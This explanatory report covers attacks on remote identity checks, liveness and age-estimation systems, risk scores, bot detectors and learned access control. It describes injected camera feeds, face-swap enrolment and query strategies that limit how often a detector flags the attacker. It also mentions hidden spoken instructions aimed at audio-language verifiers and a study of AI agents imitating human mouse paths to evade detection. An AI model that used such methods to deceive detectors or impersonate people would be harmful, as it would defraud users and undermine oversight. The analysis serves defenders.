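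Some newer verifiers combine an audio model with a language model and answer a written question about whether two recordings come from the same person. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker could influence the answer by hiding spoken instructions in a recording, just as instructions in an email can influence text-based detectors. They say researchers have only begun to study this threat.

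## Checking that a live person is in front of a real camera

A face-matching model can't detect whether a picture shows the person now holding the phone, a printed photograph or a stolen video, so a good picture of the victim will match the victim. A bank that opens accounts online therefore also needs a liveness check.

### From document to decision

A customer opening a bank account on a phone may be asked to photograph a driving licence and then take a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) divides such a check into document validation, face matching and presentation attack detection, which is the technical name for much of what liveness checks do. The bank then combines the results. Each step works only if the data it receives meets certain conditions.

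| Step | What the software decides | What has to be true of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Document | whether the card is genuine | the picture shows a physical card, and nobody has edited it |
| Match | whether the selfie and the card show the same face | the card is genuine, and the selfie shows the applicant |
| Liveness | whether a living person was in front of the camera | the picture came from the camera during this session |
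| Decision | whether to open the account | all the results belong to this session, and nobody altered them on the way |

In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for the first three steps. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, gives the results. The figures are for the median system, though the article doesn't specify whether the 99.99% is too.

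| Step | Legitimate users who passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 79% | 87% of fraudulent IDs |
| Match | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% of attempts with the most successful type of fake |

Multiplying the pass rates gives 0.79 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 75%. This agrees with DHS's finding that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. Most of them would have failed at the document step.

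Attackers can choose which step to attack. Someone who prints their own photograph on a fake licence can take a genuine selfie, because they are alive and look like the picture. At the median rates, they would succeed about 0.13 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 12% of the time. Someone with a stolen genuine licence has to fake the victim's face instead, and would succeed about 0.79 × 0.99 × 0.47 = 37% of the time if the fake matches the licence photo as well as the victim's real face would. These estimates are rough because they treat the steps as independent and assume the attacker has the most successful type of fake.

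The 99.99% figure for matching is not very reassuring here, because it applies to impostors who show their own faces. Even those impostors are more likely to pass if they resemble the user. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs. At that ratio, one false match in 10,000 would become about one in 900.

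Arun Vemury, a DHS adviser, has another explanation for why matching does so well. In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, he points out that the US government has tested face recognition independently for decades, while document and liveness checks have had much less testing. The extra testing probably helps, but the comparison is also uneven, because document and liveness checks have to catch fake licences and masks that forgers make to deceive them.

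Performance varied widely among the seven document checks described in Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only two accepted few enough fraudulent documents to meet the DHS threshold. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a real card.

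### Why a liveness model can be right about the wrong video

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera something fake, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask, while an injection attack replaces the camera's data. An attacker can inject data into the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way from the app to the remote service, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). *Virtual camera detection* (2025) focuses on the camera feed. A virtual camera is a program that other software treats as a camera, but it can supply any video. The attacker may use it to play a video of the victim prepared in advance, or to send live video of themselves with their face replaced by the victim's.

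A liveness model learns to separate pictures of living faces from pictures of fakes. It may detect fakes by the edge of a photograph or the ripples that appear when a camera films a screen. An injected video needn't have either, because the attacker doesn't hold a photograph or screen up to a camera. In the extreme case, the attacker injects a genuine recording of the victim taking a selfie. The model correctly classifies the recording as showing a living person in front of a camera, but the bank mistakes the attacker for the victim.

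Better training can't solve this extreme case. If injected recordings have the same statistical distribution as genuine selfies, any test that uses only the picture must accept both at the same rate:

P(accept | injected recording) = P(accept | genuine selfie)

A model that passes 96% of legitimate users would also pass 96% of these recordings. Generated faces may contain flaws that software can detect, but detecting them becomes harder as the generators improve. To reject a perfect recording, the system needs information that isn't in the picture.

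Encrypting the connection doesn't show whether video comes from a real camera. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains that existing operating systems can't verify this, so an attacker can insert a false video before encryption, and the connection then delivers it intact.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested three ways of controlling the camera input on ten providers of selfie-based age checks. Presentation attacks were the least effective but still worked on five of the ten.

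### Analysing the picture

Passive liveness checks analyse a picture or video without asking the user to do anything more. Their main drawback for legitimate users is wrongful rejection. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, using images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations.

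They used two standard measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. For a detector of fakes, these are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still images.

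| Attack | APCER when BPCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Even the best algorithm had to reject one in five genuine images to stop 99% of type 4 attacks. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so the public can't tell what the hardest ones were. Different algorithms did best in different rows, so a buyer of one product can't expect all of these results. The test included only 207 images of silicone masks, so an algorithm that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of about 1.4%.

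Hiding the edges of the photograph and the attacker's hands raised the error rates of every algorithm, in some cases considerably, so the algorithms had apparently relied partly on the surroundings. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the total outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

The effectiveness of passive products still varied widely in 2025. Only one of the 12 that DHS tested met the agency's threshold for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected less than 0.5% of genuine presentations.

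### Asking for a response

In an active liveness check, the user has to do something, such as turn their head or blink. The app can also show a random sequence of coloured lights or shapes on the screen and look for their reflection in the user's face or eyes. If the sequence has five shapes, each chosen uniformly at random from four, a video recorded in advance has a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of containing the right sequence.

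Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, presented the eye-reflection method at a 2026 industry conference. She argued that a deepfake would have to reproduce the shapes reflected in the eye and change them in real time, without knowing which shape would come next. That is much harder than playing a recording, but Biometric Update gives no error rates for the method. It might work less well for people who wear glasses or are in bright sunlight.

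Active checks require more from legitimate users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier DHS round with 660 participants, in which the median active system correctly passed them 85% of the time, while the median passive system made no errors. The active systems failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. In the 2025 round, an active system from Idemia wrongly rejected 4.8% of genuine presentations and accepted 3.3% of attacks. Transactions took 23 seconds on average.

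Active checks can also fail against a live attacker. In July 2026 Google introduced selfie video, which lets locked-out users back into their accounts. Users set it up by recording a short video with guided head movements (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026, *Introducing selfie for sign-in*). Google compares a later video with the saved one, requires simple movements, and uses further protections against fake videos and suspicious sign-ins.

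In a test reported in August, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, enrolled synthetic faces on an account it owned. Khambholia describes the method in *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*. An employee made the movements Google prompted for while commercial software replaced the employee's face with another in real time. Both of the company's complete attempts succeeded.

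Two successes in two attempts show that the attack can work, but are little evidence of how often it does. An attack that worked only 22% of the time would still succeed on both attempts about 5% of the time. Khambholia stresses that both attempts used the same computer set-up and that success rates could differ for other devices, browsers and accounts.

The company also tested only enrolment, where Google had no saved face to compare with the new one. An attacker trying to recover someone else's account has to match the saved video and get past any other checks. Khambholia says the test doesn't demonstrate an account takeover or show that a different person could later use the synthetic face to get in. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* opens with the broader claim that the liveness checks fail to protect log-in and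 recovery, but the experiment doesn't support that claim.

False enrolment could still matter, because Google would then compare future videos with a face that isn't the account owner's. But someone who had already broken into an account might be able to enrol their own face, so a synthetic one would mainly help them hide their identity.

Matching a chosen victim is harder than enrolling any convincing face. Schuckers showed two face-swapping apps, one of which matched the target in every frame. The other looked convincing at a glance but couldn't follow the person's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched. She also found that most fakes in the public datasets used to train detectors didn't match the person they imitated. These detectors may therefore have been trained on few fakes that would get past the matching step.

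### Evidence about the camera and the device

To detect video that didn't come from an ordinary camera, a service can check whether the app is running on a simulated phone, whether someone has disabled the phone's built-in protections, or whether the video comes from a known virtual camera. Some phones support device attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the state of the device or app. The service may compare this evidence with details of the session, such as whether the same device has just applied under ten other names.

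These checks can catch a flawless video because they don't depend on what it shows. They are less reliable when the evidence comes from software the attacker controls. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* warns that someone with access to a device can easily manipulate how it registers a camera, so a camera's name is weak evidence that the camera is real.

Legitimate users can also look suspicious. Someone may have installed a virtual camera to blur the background in video calls, or replaced the operating system on an old phone to keep it working. A strict service would turn these people away or send them to a branch. Collecting details about devices also reduces users' privacy, even if they pass.

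Cryptography can provide stronger evidence if the camera itself has a secret key. The service sends a random number n for this session, and the camera returns the video together with a signature:

signature = Sign(k, H(video) ‖ n)

Here k is the camera's secret key, H(video) is a short fingerprint of the video, and ‖ means the camera joins the two values before signing them. The service checks the signature with a matching public key. If an attacker changes the video, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature. An old video fails too, because its signature contains a different random number.

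The signature proves where the video came from, provided the key is still secret. But a camera will also sign a video of a photograph, so the service still needs a liveness check to tell whether a living person was there. Compressing or cropping the video after signing breaks the signature, so a trusted part of the device has to make these changes before signing the result. Users would need a device with suitable hardware, which could exclude people with older or cheaper phones.

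Another approach is to rely less on the camera. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* quotes Victor Mendez, head of marketing at Verifyo, who recommends using identity data signed by the issuer. The service can check the signature instead of judging a picture of a card. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences in September 2026 (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*).

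A signed licence addresses forgery, the problem behind the 13% of fraudulent IDs that the median document system missed, but it doesn't by itself show who is holding the phone. The service still depends on the phone's lock or another face check, and on how carefully the issuer gave out the licence. People without a compatible phone, or whose state doesn't issue mobile licences, need another way to prove who they are.

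### What the testing standards cover

A vendor may advertise that its product has passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The standard sets out how to measure and report performance and classifies known types of attack. It covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a mask in front of the camera. It does not cover injection or the security of the whole system, so a product can pass with excellent results even if it accepts any video from a virtual camera.

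The European standards body CEN addresses part of this gap in its technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It covers attacks that replace or modify a face image or other biometric sample before the software extracts its features. Its tests also measure how well a system recognises legitimate users. The scope published by CEN (2025) excludes presentation attacks, attacks at other points in the system, and the evaluation of cryptographic components such as secure chips.

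A buyer therefore needs evidence from both kinds of test, and a separate assessment of any signing hardware. But neither standard covers whether the licence is genuine. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), intended as an international standard for injection attacks, was still a first working draft that year.

### The 2026 extension to deepfakes

DHS announced a second round of its rally in September 2026. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the new round explicitly targets deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Its liveness track will use several types of fake, which DHS plans to update regularly. That should make it harder for vendors to prepare only for attacks they already know.

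The document track counts a system error as a rejection, so DHS records a successful detection when the software fails to process a fraudulent licence and a false rejection when it fails to process a genuine one. This is reasonable for a service that refuses every document it can't read. But if a service sends those documents to a human reviewer, the result also depends on the reviewer.

A new experimental track will test deepfake detectors against several ways of generating fakes. DHS is asking each participating company for 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but others may miss. This should show whether a detector works on unfamiliar kinds of fake. However, participants will submit only images that their own products already detect, so DHS also needs the outside contributions it is seeking in order to find fakes that every product misses.

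As DHS has described it, the deepfake track tests whether software recognises synthetic media. A detector could recognise all synthetic media and still accept an injected recording of a real person, because that recording contains nothing synthetic. Applications for the deepfake and liveness tracks should open in December, with testing continuing into 2027. DHS will publish the results under aliases unless companies choose to identify themselves, so a bank may have to ask its supplier which results are for the product it uses.

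## Permission granted by behaviour, age or risk score

A website that has to keep children out can estimate a visitor's age from a selfie and let them in if the estimate is high enough, without knowing who they are. Similarly, a bank can approve a payment because it resembles the customer's usual spending, and a ticket shop can sell only to visitors who move the mouse as people do. In each case, the software infers an attribute or a risk and uses that estimate to decide whether the person or request may proceed. Unlike a password, an adult face or a normal shopping habit isn't secret, so an attacker can try to copy it.

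### Why attackers imitate

An attacker who follows a gradient looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who copies ordinary behaviour doesn't need the classifier to have any such flaw. Let P be the distribution of legitimate requests, as the system measures them, and Q the distribution of imitations. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. For every possible classifier,

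share of imitations accepted ≥ share of legitimate requests accepted − d

What the system measures limits the gap between its acceptance rates for legitimate requests and imitations. If the largest possible gap, d, is 0.2 and the system accepts 98% of legitimate requests, it must accept at least 78% of imitations. For a perfect copy, such as an injected recording of a genuine selfie, d is zero. To accept fewer imitations than d allows, the defender has to reject more legitimate users or measure something the attacker copies badly.

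Imitation can work even if the attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Some malware generates domain names to contact its operators, and Li describes an attack on the detectors that look for these names. The attack changed two characters at random in well-known legitimate names. Retraining the detectors on the altered names didn't bring detection up to a practical level, and the detector considered most effective caught only about 55% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

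An attacker who copies each feature of a customer's behaviour separately may still be detected. Suppose a customer makes small purchases at lunchtime and large ones on Saturdays. If a large purchase is made on a Tuesday lunchtime, the amount and the hour are each ordinary for this customer, but the combination is unusual.

### Estimating age from a face

Unlike face matching, age estimation doesn't compare the face with a stored one. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measures its accuracy. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The table gives results for three of them, including those with the lowest and highest mean errors, on photographs taken in US immigration offices. An algorithm "passes" someone if it estimates their age at or above the threshold.

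| Developer | Mean error, ages 18–24 | 14-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Yoti, latest version tested | 3.3 years | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The mean error is a poor guide to how many minors get through, because it counts underestimates as well as overestimates and doesn't show how many errors are large. One algorithm from the Czech Technical University had a mean error of 2.5 years, compared with 2.6 for one from Idemia. But at a threshold of 25, the Czech algorithm passed 6.4% of 17-year-olds, while Idemia's passed 1.9%.

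The thresholds are well above the legal age of 18 to allow for these errors. Adults estimated to be below the threshold must prove their age in another way, such as with an identity document. The next table shows the trade-off for Regula's algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues' index for minors weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to try. It is useful for comparing thresholds but isn't the share of minors who pass. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. The last column shows what these adult figures would be if every estimate were exact.

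| Threshold | Index for minors passed | Adults sent to another check | With exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.021 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.003 | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.001 | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.001 | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The values in the last two columns are close, so nearly all the inconvenience comes from the buffer. A more accurate algorithm would help adults mainly by allowing a lower threshold. Young adults are affected most. With the threshold at 25, Regula's algorithm sends 88% of 20-year-olds to another check, and those without a suitable document may not get in at all.

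The error rate also varies by sex and region of birth. At the same threshold, the algorithm passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 1.3% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia, and 0.2% of 17-year-old boys born in East Asia. Some minors are therefore much more likely than others to pass without trying to deceive anyone.

Estimates for the same person also vary from photograph to photograph. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 photographs from an artist's series of daily self-portraits. Estimates for successive days differed by about one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm, probably because of changes in clothing, hair, lighting and camera noise. A 17-year-old whose estimate is just below the threshold might therefore pass with another photograph.

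Developers are still improving age estimation algorithms. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 update, a new ROC algorithm had the lowest mean error of all submissions for South Asian women and girls, at 2.5 years.

None of these figures measures how well age checks resist attack, because NIST didn't test disguises, make-up or fake faces. Any convincing adult face can get a minor in, because it doesn't have to match a particular person. *X-rated Compliance Theater* found that selfie-based age checks could be bypassed by showing fakes to the camera or by controlling its input in other ways.

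A minor can also ask an older friend to pose for the selfie. The age estimate is then correct, and a liveness check correctly finds a living person. The service could compare later selfies with the first one, but it would have to keep a photograph or an embedding. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that age estimation can work without storing either, which protects users' privacy. A service that stores neither can't tell whether the person who passed the check is the one using the account.

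### Login and payment scores

A login risk score estimates how likely it is that someone other than the account's owner has entered the correct password. Suppose a service calculates this score from the device, the country and the hour. The table gives invented probabilities for one account.

| Observation | If the owner logs in | If an attacker logs in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 5% | 90% | 18 |
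| Unusual country | 2% | 60% | 30 |
| Unusual hour | 4% | 20% | 5 |

If one login in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the three observations are independent, the odds that a login with all three is an attack are about 18 × 30 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.27, or a 21% chance, so the service would probably ask for a code.

An attacker who connects through a computer in the owner's country, at an hour when the owner is usually awake, changes the ratios from 30 and 5 to about 0.41 and 0.83. The estimated risk falls to about 0.06%, although the device is still new. The score is working as intended, because most logins from a new device in the usual place come from the owner.

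A device is harder to copy if it signs each login with a secret key. But owners lose and replace phones, so the service needs another way to let them in, and an attacker can use it by claiming to be an owner with a new phone.

Payment-fraud scores have a similar weakness, but a fraudster also has to make money. Suppose a stolen card has a 10% chance of getting a £900 purchase approved and a 95% chance for a £60 purchase like the ones its owner makes. The expected gains are £90 and £57. The fraudster gains less on average from the small purchase, but can repeat it until the number of purchases looks unusual. Imitating the owner therefore limits how much the fraudster can take, even when the score misses the fraud. The goods or money also have to reach the fraudster, so a new delivery address or recipient can be better evidence than the amount.

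In some scams, the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment, and so doesn't have to imitate them. The bank sees the customer's own phone, location and typing, and a risk score based mainly on these will be low. The recipient and purpose of the payment may be the only unusual things about it.

### Telling people from automated agents

Websites also use behaviour to keep out automated visitors, such as programs that buy up tickets. Older bots follow a fixed script, but an AI agent can read a page, decide what to do and operate an ordinary browser. Some agents identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so a website can decide whether to admit them. If an agent doesn't, the website has to infer what it is.

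In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which the language model Claude carried out ten kinds of web task through a common browser-automation tool. They trained four detectors on sessions from humans and simulated bots, but not from agents. Three classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth detected them all.

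The researchers then trained detectors with agents as a third class, and these missed no agents. They argue that a detector needs the extra class because agents are neither people nor traditional bots. But the new detectors were also trained on examples of agents. The researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector trained with agents labelled as bots would catch them too, although the website couldn't use it to distinguish agents from traditional bots.

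To see whether imitation would help, they tested agents at five levels:

| Imitation | Sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 1,025 |
| Curved cursor paths, with human-like pauses and click lengths | 150 |
| Paths from a neural network trained on human movements | 300 |
| The same, with slight tremor and more human timing | 300 |
| Recorded human cursor paths, adapted to the page | 524 |

The detectors caught every session at every level. The agents copied recorded human mouse paths, but the automation tool still issued the clicks. A physical mouse produces a stream of small movement events before a click, and the tool doesn't.

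In the test data, a classifier that used the number of mouse-movement events per second and the variation in click length found every agent and never misclassified a person or a bot as one. With the event rate alone, it found only 70% of the agents that weren't imitating anyone. The absence of scroll-wheel events was another sign, and removing any single signal didn't help the agents.

A classifier that used only one other measure, the straightness of the cursor's path, labelled every visitor an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but only a third of its labels were correct.

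Perfect detection in this test doesn't mean that people and agents are always easy to tell apart by their behaviour. The human recordings came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. These people didn't scroll or type, so the comparison can't show how well missing scroll events would separate agents from people reading a page. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test without features tied to scrolling and typing and still caught every agent, so differences between the tasks are a less likely explanation for the result. But the human and agent sessions also came from different recording systems, which might affect the event rate.

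The study used one language model and one automation tool. It excluded agents that send input through the operating system, as if from a real mouse, and the researchers expect such agents would probably evade their detector. Two of the researchers work for a security company. The result is good evidence that imitating cursor paths isn't enough to hide agents of the kind they tested, but an attacker who can change how the input reaches the browser may not leave the same traces.

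Mouse movements can also be used to authenticate individual users, and Choudhary and colleagues cite work on this from 2004 and 2007. An agent that wants to look human can replay anyone's movements, but someone who wants to pass as Ana has to move the mouse as Ana does. This makes the attacker's task harder, as it is in face matching. The defender's task is harder too, because an impostor with a real mouse produces all the normal events. The system would have to rely on differences between people instead of the signals that exposed the automation tool.

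### Access rules learned from examples

Organisations often use software to decide who may open a file or use a system. Traditionally, an administrator writes the rules. A learned access-control system instead uses a model trained on past decisions, with attributes of the employee and the requested resource as inputs. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) describes how an attacker could alter these attributes to gain permission. It also notes that some attributes are more trustworthy than others, so an attacker can't freely change the whole record.

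Suppose a hospital's model adds up points and opens a patient's record to an employee who scores 5 or more. Being a doctor adds 3 points, and being assigned to the patient's ward adds another 3. The personnel department and the staff rota supply these two attributes. The employee can also state that the case is an emergency, which adds 2 points, and that they are working on a relevant project, which adds 1.

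| Employee | Points from trusted attributes | Highest possible score | Can get access by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 0 | 3 | no |
| Doctor from another ward | 3 | 6 | yes |

Protecting some attributes stops certain employees completely but leaves others with an easy attack. A doctor from another ward only has to make the statements that a doctor in a real emergency would make, so the combination of attributes doesn't look strange.

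How much protection fixed attributes give depends on which ones are fixed. In the network experiments of Sheatsley and colleagues, locking randomly chosen features often didn't stop the attack. An organisation can choose deliberately, giving most of the weight to attributes that the requester can't edit and limiting how much the others can add.

Software may also be able to test every lie an employee could tell. If employees fill in four fields with five options each, there are only 5⁴ = 625 combinations for each employee and resource. The software can try them all and list the employees who could gain access by changing their answers. This works even if the model is a complicated neural network, provided that the fields have few options and the other attributes really are fixed.

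An attacker might also leave information out, which *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) calls an attribute-hiding attack. Suppose the hospital's model subtracts 6 points for a suspended employee. A suspended doctor assigned to the ward scores 0, or at most 3 with both statements. If the doctor can hide the suspension and the software treats a missing value as zero, the score rises to 6 and the record opens. The hospital can prevent this by fetching the employment status itself and refusing access when it is missing.

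*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* predicts that learned systems will work alongside traditional rules, and doesn't recommend replacing those rules immediately. In the hospital, a written rule could refuse every suspended employee before the model calculates a score. A suspended doctor would then be refused whatever their other attributes, as long as the suspension is recorded correctly.

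## What the attacker knows, and how many tries they get

A doctor who wants to open a record on another ward can lie on the access form, but has to know which statements raise the score the hospital's software gives the request. With a copy of the scoring formula, they can work out the right lie before submitting anything. If the software shows their score, they can change one statement at a time and see how the score moves. They learn less if it shows only "granted" or "refused", and if the answer goes to a supervisor the next morning, they may get only one try. People who attack other classifiers also differ in what they know and how many tries they get.

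| What the attacker sees | Method open to them |
|---|---|
| The full model | follow the gradient |
| Scores | estimate the gradient from changes in the score |
| Decisions only | search along the boundary between the two decisions |
| Late answers or none | prepare the input on a substitute model, or guess |

### Following or estimating the gradient

An attacker with the full model can follow its gradient in small steps on their own computer, without sending anything to the target. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran such an attack 100 times on an image classifier. It succeeded every time, after an average of about 7 queries to the model. The attack needed about 21 queries against a second classifier, whose training had included attacked images.

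If the attacker sees only scores, they can estimate the gradient by experiment. Brightening one pixel and noting the change in the score gives the slope for that pixel, but a picture with 10,000 pixels then needs 10,001 queries for a single gradient. A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once, in n random directions uᵢ:

estimated gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σ s(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here s is the score and σ sets the size of the trial changes. Directions that raise the score get more weight, so the sum tends to point toward higher scores. Other attacks change a random patch of the picture and keep the change if the score improves, without estimating a gradient. With a method of this kind, Eykholt and colleagues needed about 63 queries on the ordinary classifier and 72 on the hardened one. Montaruli and colleagues also relied on seeing scores when they evaded phishing detectors with 30 queries per page.

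### Searching with decisions alone

A yes-or-no answer usually doesn't show whether a change has helped, except at the boundary, where a tiny change can flip the decision. The attacker therefore starts with an input that passes, such as a harmless picture, and blends it with the forbidden one until the decision flips. They then try slightly different directions and keep those in which the boundary lies closer to the forbidden picture.

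The original attack of this type needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compares it with later attacks on a standard photograph classifier. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the change to an L2 norm of 10 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) or an L∞ norm of 8 (with pixel values from 0 to 255). A query counts as flagged if the classifier assigns it the class the attacker wants to escape.

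| How the attack searches | Norm | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the distance to the boundary in many directions | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Takes random steps along the boundary | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Checks only whether a direction is shorter | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| Tests random points around a boundary point | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| The same | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| Reverses the change in blocks of pixels | L∞ | 328 | 244 |

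### Why flagged queries matter more

Research papers usually rank attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is misleading when a flag has consequences. A social platform hardly notices another holiday photo, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading banned pictures. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Under Meta's published rules in 2023, an account got a one-day restriction after seven violations and a 30-day restriction after ten, while a single album could hold 1,000 photos. From rules like these, they estimate that one account can make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

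An attacker can trade one kind for the other. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,024 positions between a harmless picture and a forbidden one.

| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | about 5 |
| Take steps of 32 from the harmless end, then single steps | 64 | 2 |
| Take single steps from the harmless end | 1,024 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on a commercial detector of sexual images. The best existing attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Their version needed 311 queries, 38% more, but the detector flagged only 79. If a platform tolerates seven violations per account and can't tell that the accounts belong to the same person, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. Under the formula, the new version is better for the attacker as soon as a flag counts about as much as one extra query. The changes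 to the pictures were large enough to notice, though they left the content recognisable.

For changes limited by the L2 norm, the trade is much less attractive. The stealthiest version cut flagged queries from the 953 in the earlier table to about 610, but made more than a million unflagged ones. That is roughly 3,300 extra queries for each flag avoided, which is within the estimated cost range of a flag but hardly practical. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the search to any ratio between the cost of a flag and the cost of a query. If a flag costs only a few times as much as another query, the best next test lies between the midpoint and the harmless end.

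### Substitute models and guesswork

An attacker who needs to avoid being flagged can train a substitute model for the same task, use its gradient to craft an input, and send the target only the finished version. Such inputs often transfer to the target because models trained on similar data share weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues describe a case in which security researchers noticed that an email security company was writing its model's scores into the headers of scanned messages. The researchers sent a large number of emails, collected the scores and trained a substitute on them. But an attacker who learns from the target's outputs must also submit examples of what the target is meant to catch, so collecting the training data can itself get the attacker flagged.

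Transfer can also fail. In a 2021 malware contest, a team from the security company Kaspersky trained a substitute model on public data and used its gradient to alter malicious files. The altered files evaded other models the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest models still detected them. The team suspected that these models either did not use the features it had changed or removed the added parts.

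Some systems never show outsiders a decision. If a company's network monitor detects malware, the malware's operator may notice only that the infected computer has stopped responding, perhaps days later, and someone may just have switched it off. Published attacks on such systems can assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Eykholt and colleagues criticise a study of software that looks for improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker was a member of staff who had the full model. When the attacker also had the complete access log, the software missed 77% of the forbidden accesses and all of the accesses made to cover them. With only part of the log, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even that part held about 24,700 accesses a week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. The estimate is rough, because one patient can generate several accesses,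 but the gap is more than a hundredfold.

Most attackers in this position probably guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues report in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that people from industry repeatedly made this observation at a research seminar.

### How repeated tries add up

An attacker with a small chance of success on each try can still get in by trying repeatedly. If each try has an independent 2% chance and the service allows five, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, by the formula used for the voice systems. Someone who makes five tries on each of 200 accounts can expect to get into about 19 of them.

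The number of accounts the attacker gets into falls to about four if a fake that fails once on an account always fails there. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the formula gives too low a figure. For example, if their chance of success rises from 2% on the first try to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% on the next four, their chance of getting into an account within five tries is 27%, or about 54 accounts.

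The average of 19 holds whether or not the accounts are independent. But if their outcomes are linked, for example because they all depend on the same software update, the actual number could be far from 19.

### Lockouts, delays and hidden scores

Eykholt and colleagues point out that login systems limit the number of wrong passwords, while research on evasion mostly lets the attacker query a model as often as they like. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, cutting the limit from five tries per account to one lowers a chosen victim's risk from 9.6% to 2%. The limit protects the service as a whole much less. An attacker who doesn't care whose account they get can try 200 accounts once each and expect to get into four, with a 98% chance of getting into at least one.

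Lockouts also affect owners. An owner with a bandaged face may fail five face checks in a row, even if the system wrongly rejects its owner only 4% of the time. The odds of that would be one in ten million if the rejections were independent, but the bandage affects every attempt. A stranger can also lock an owner out on purpose by failing repeatedly.

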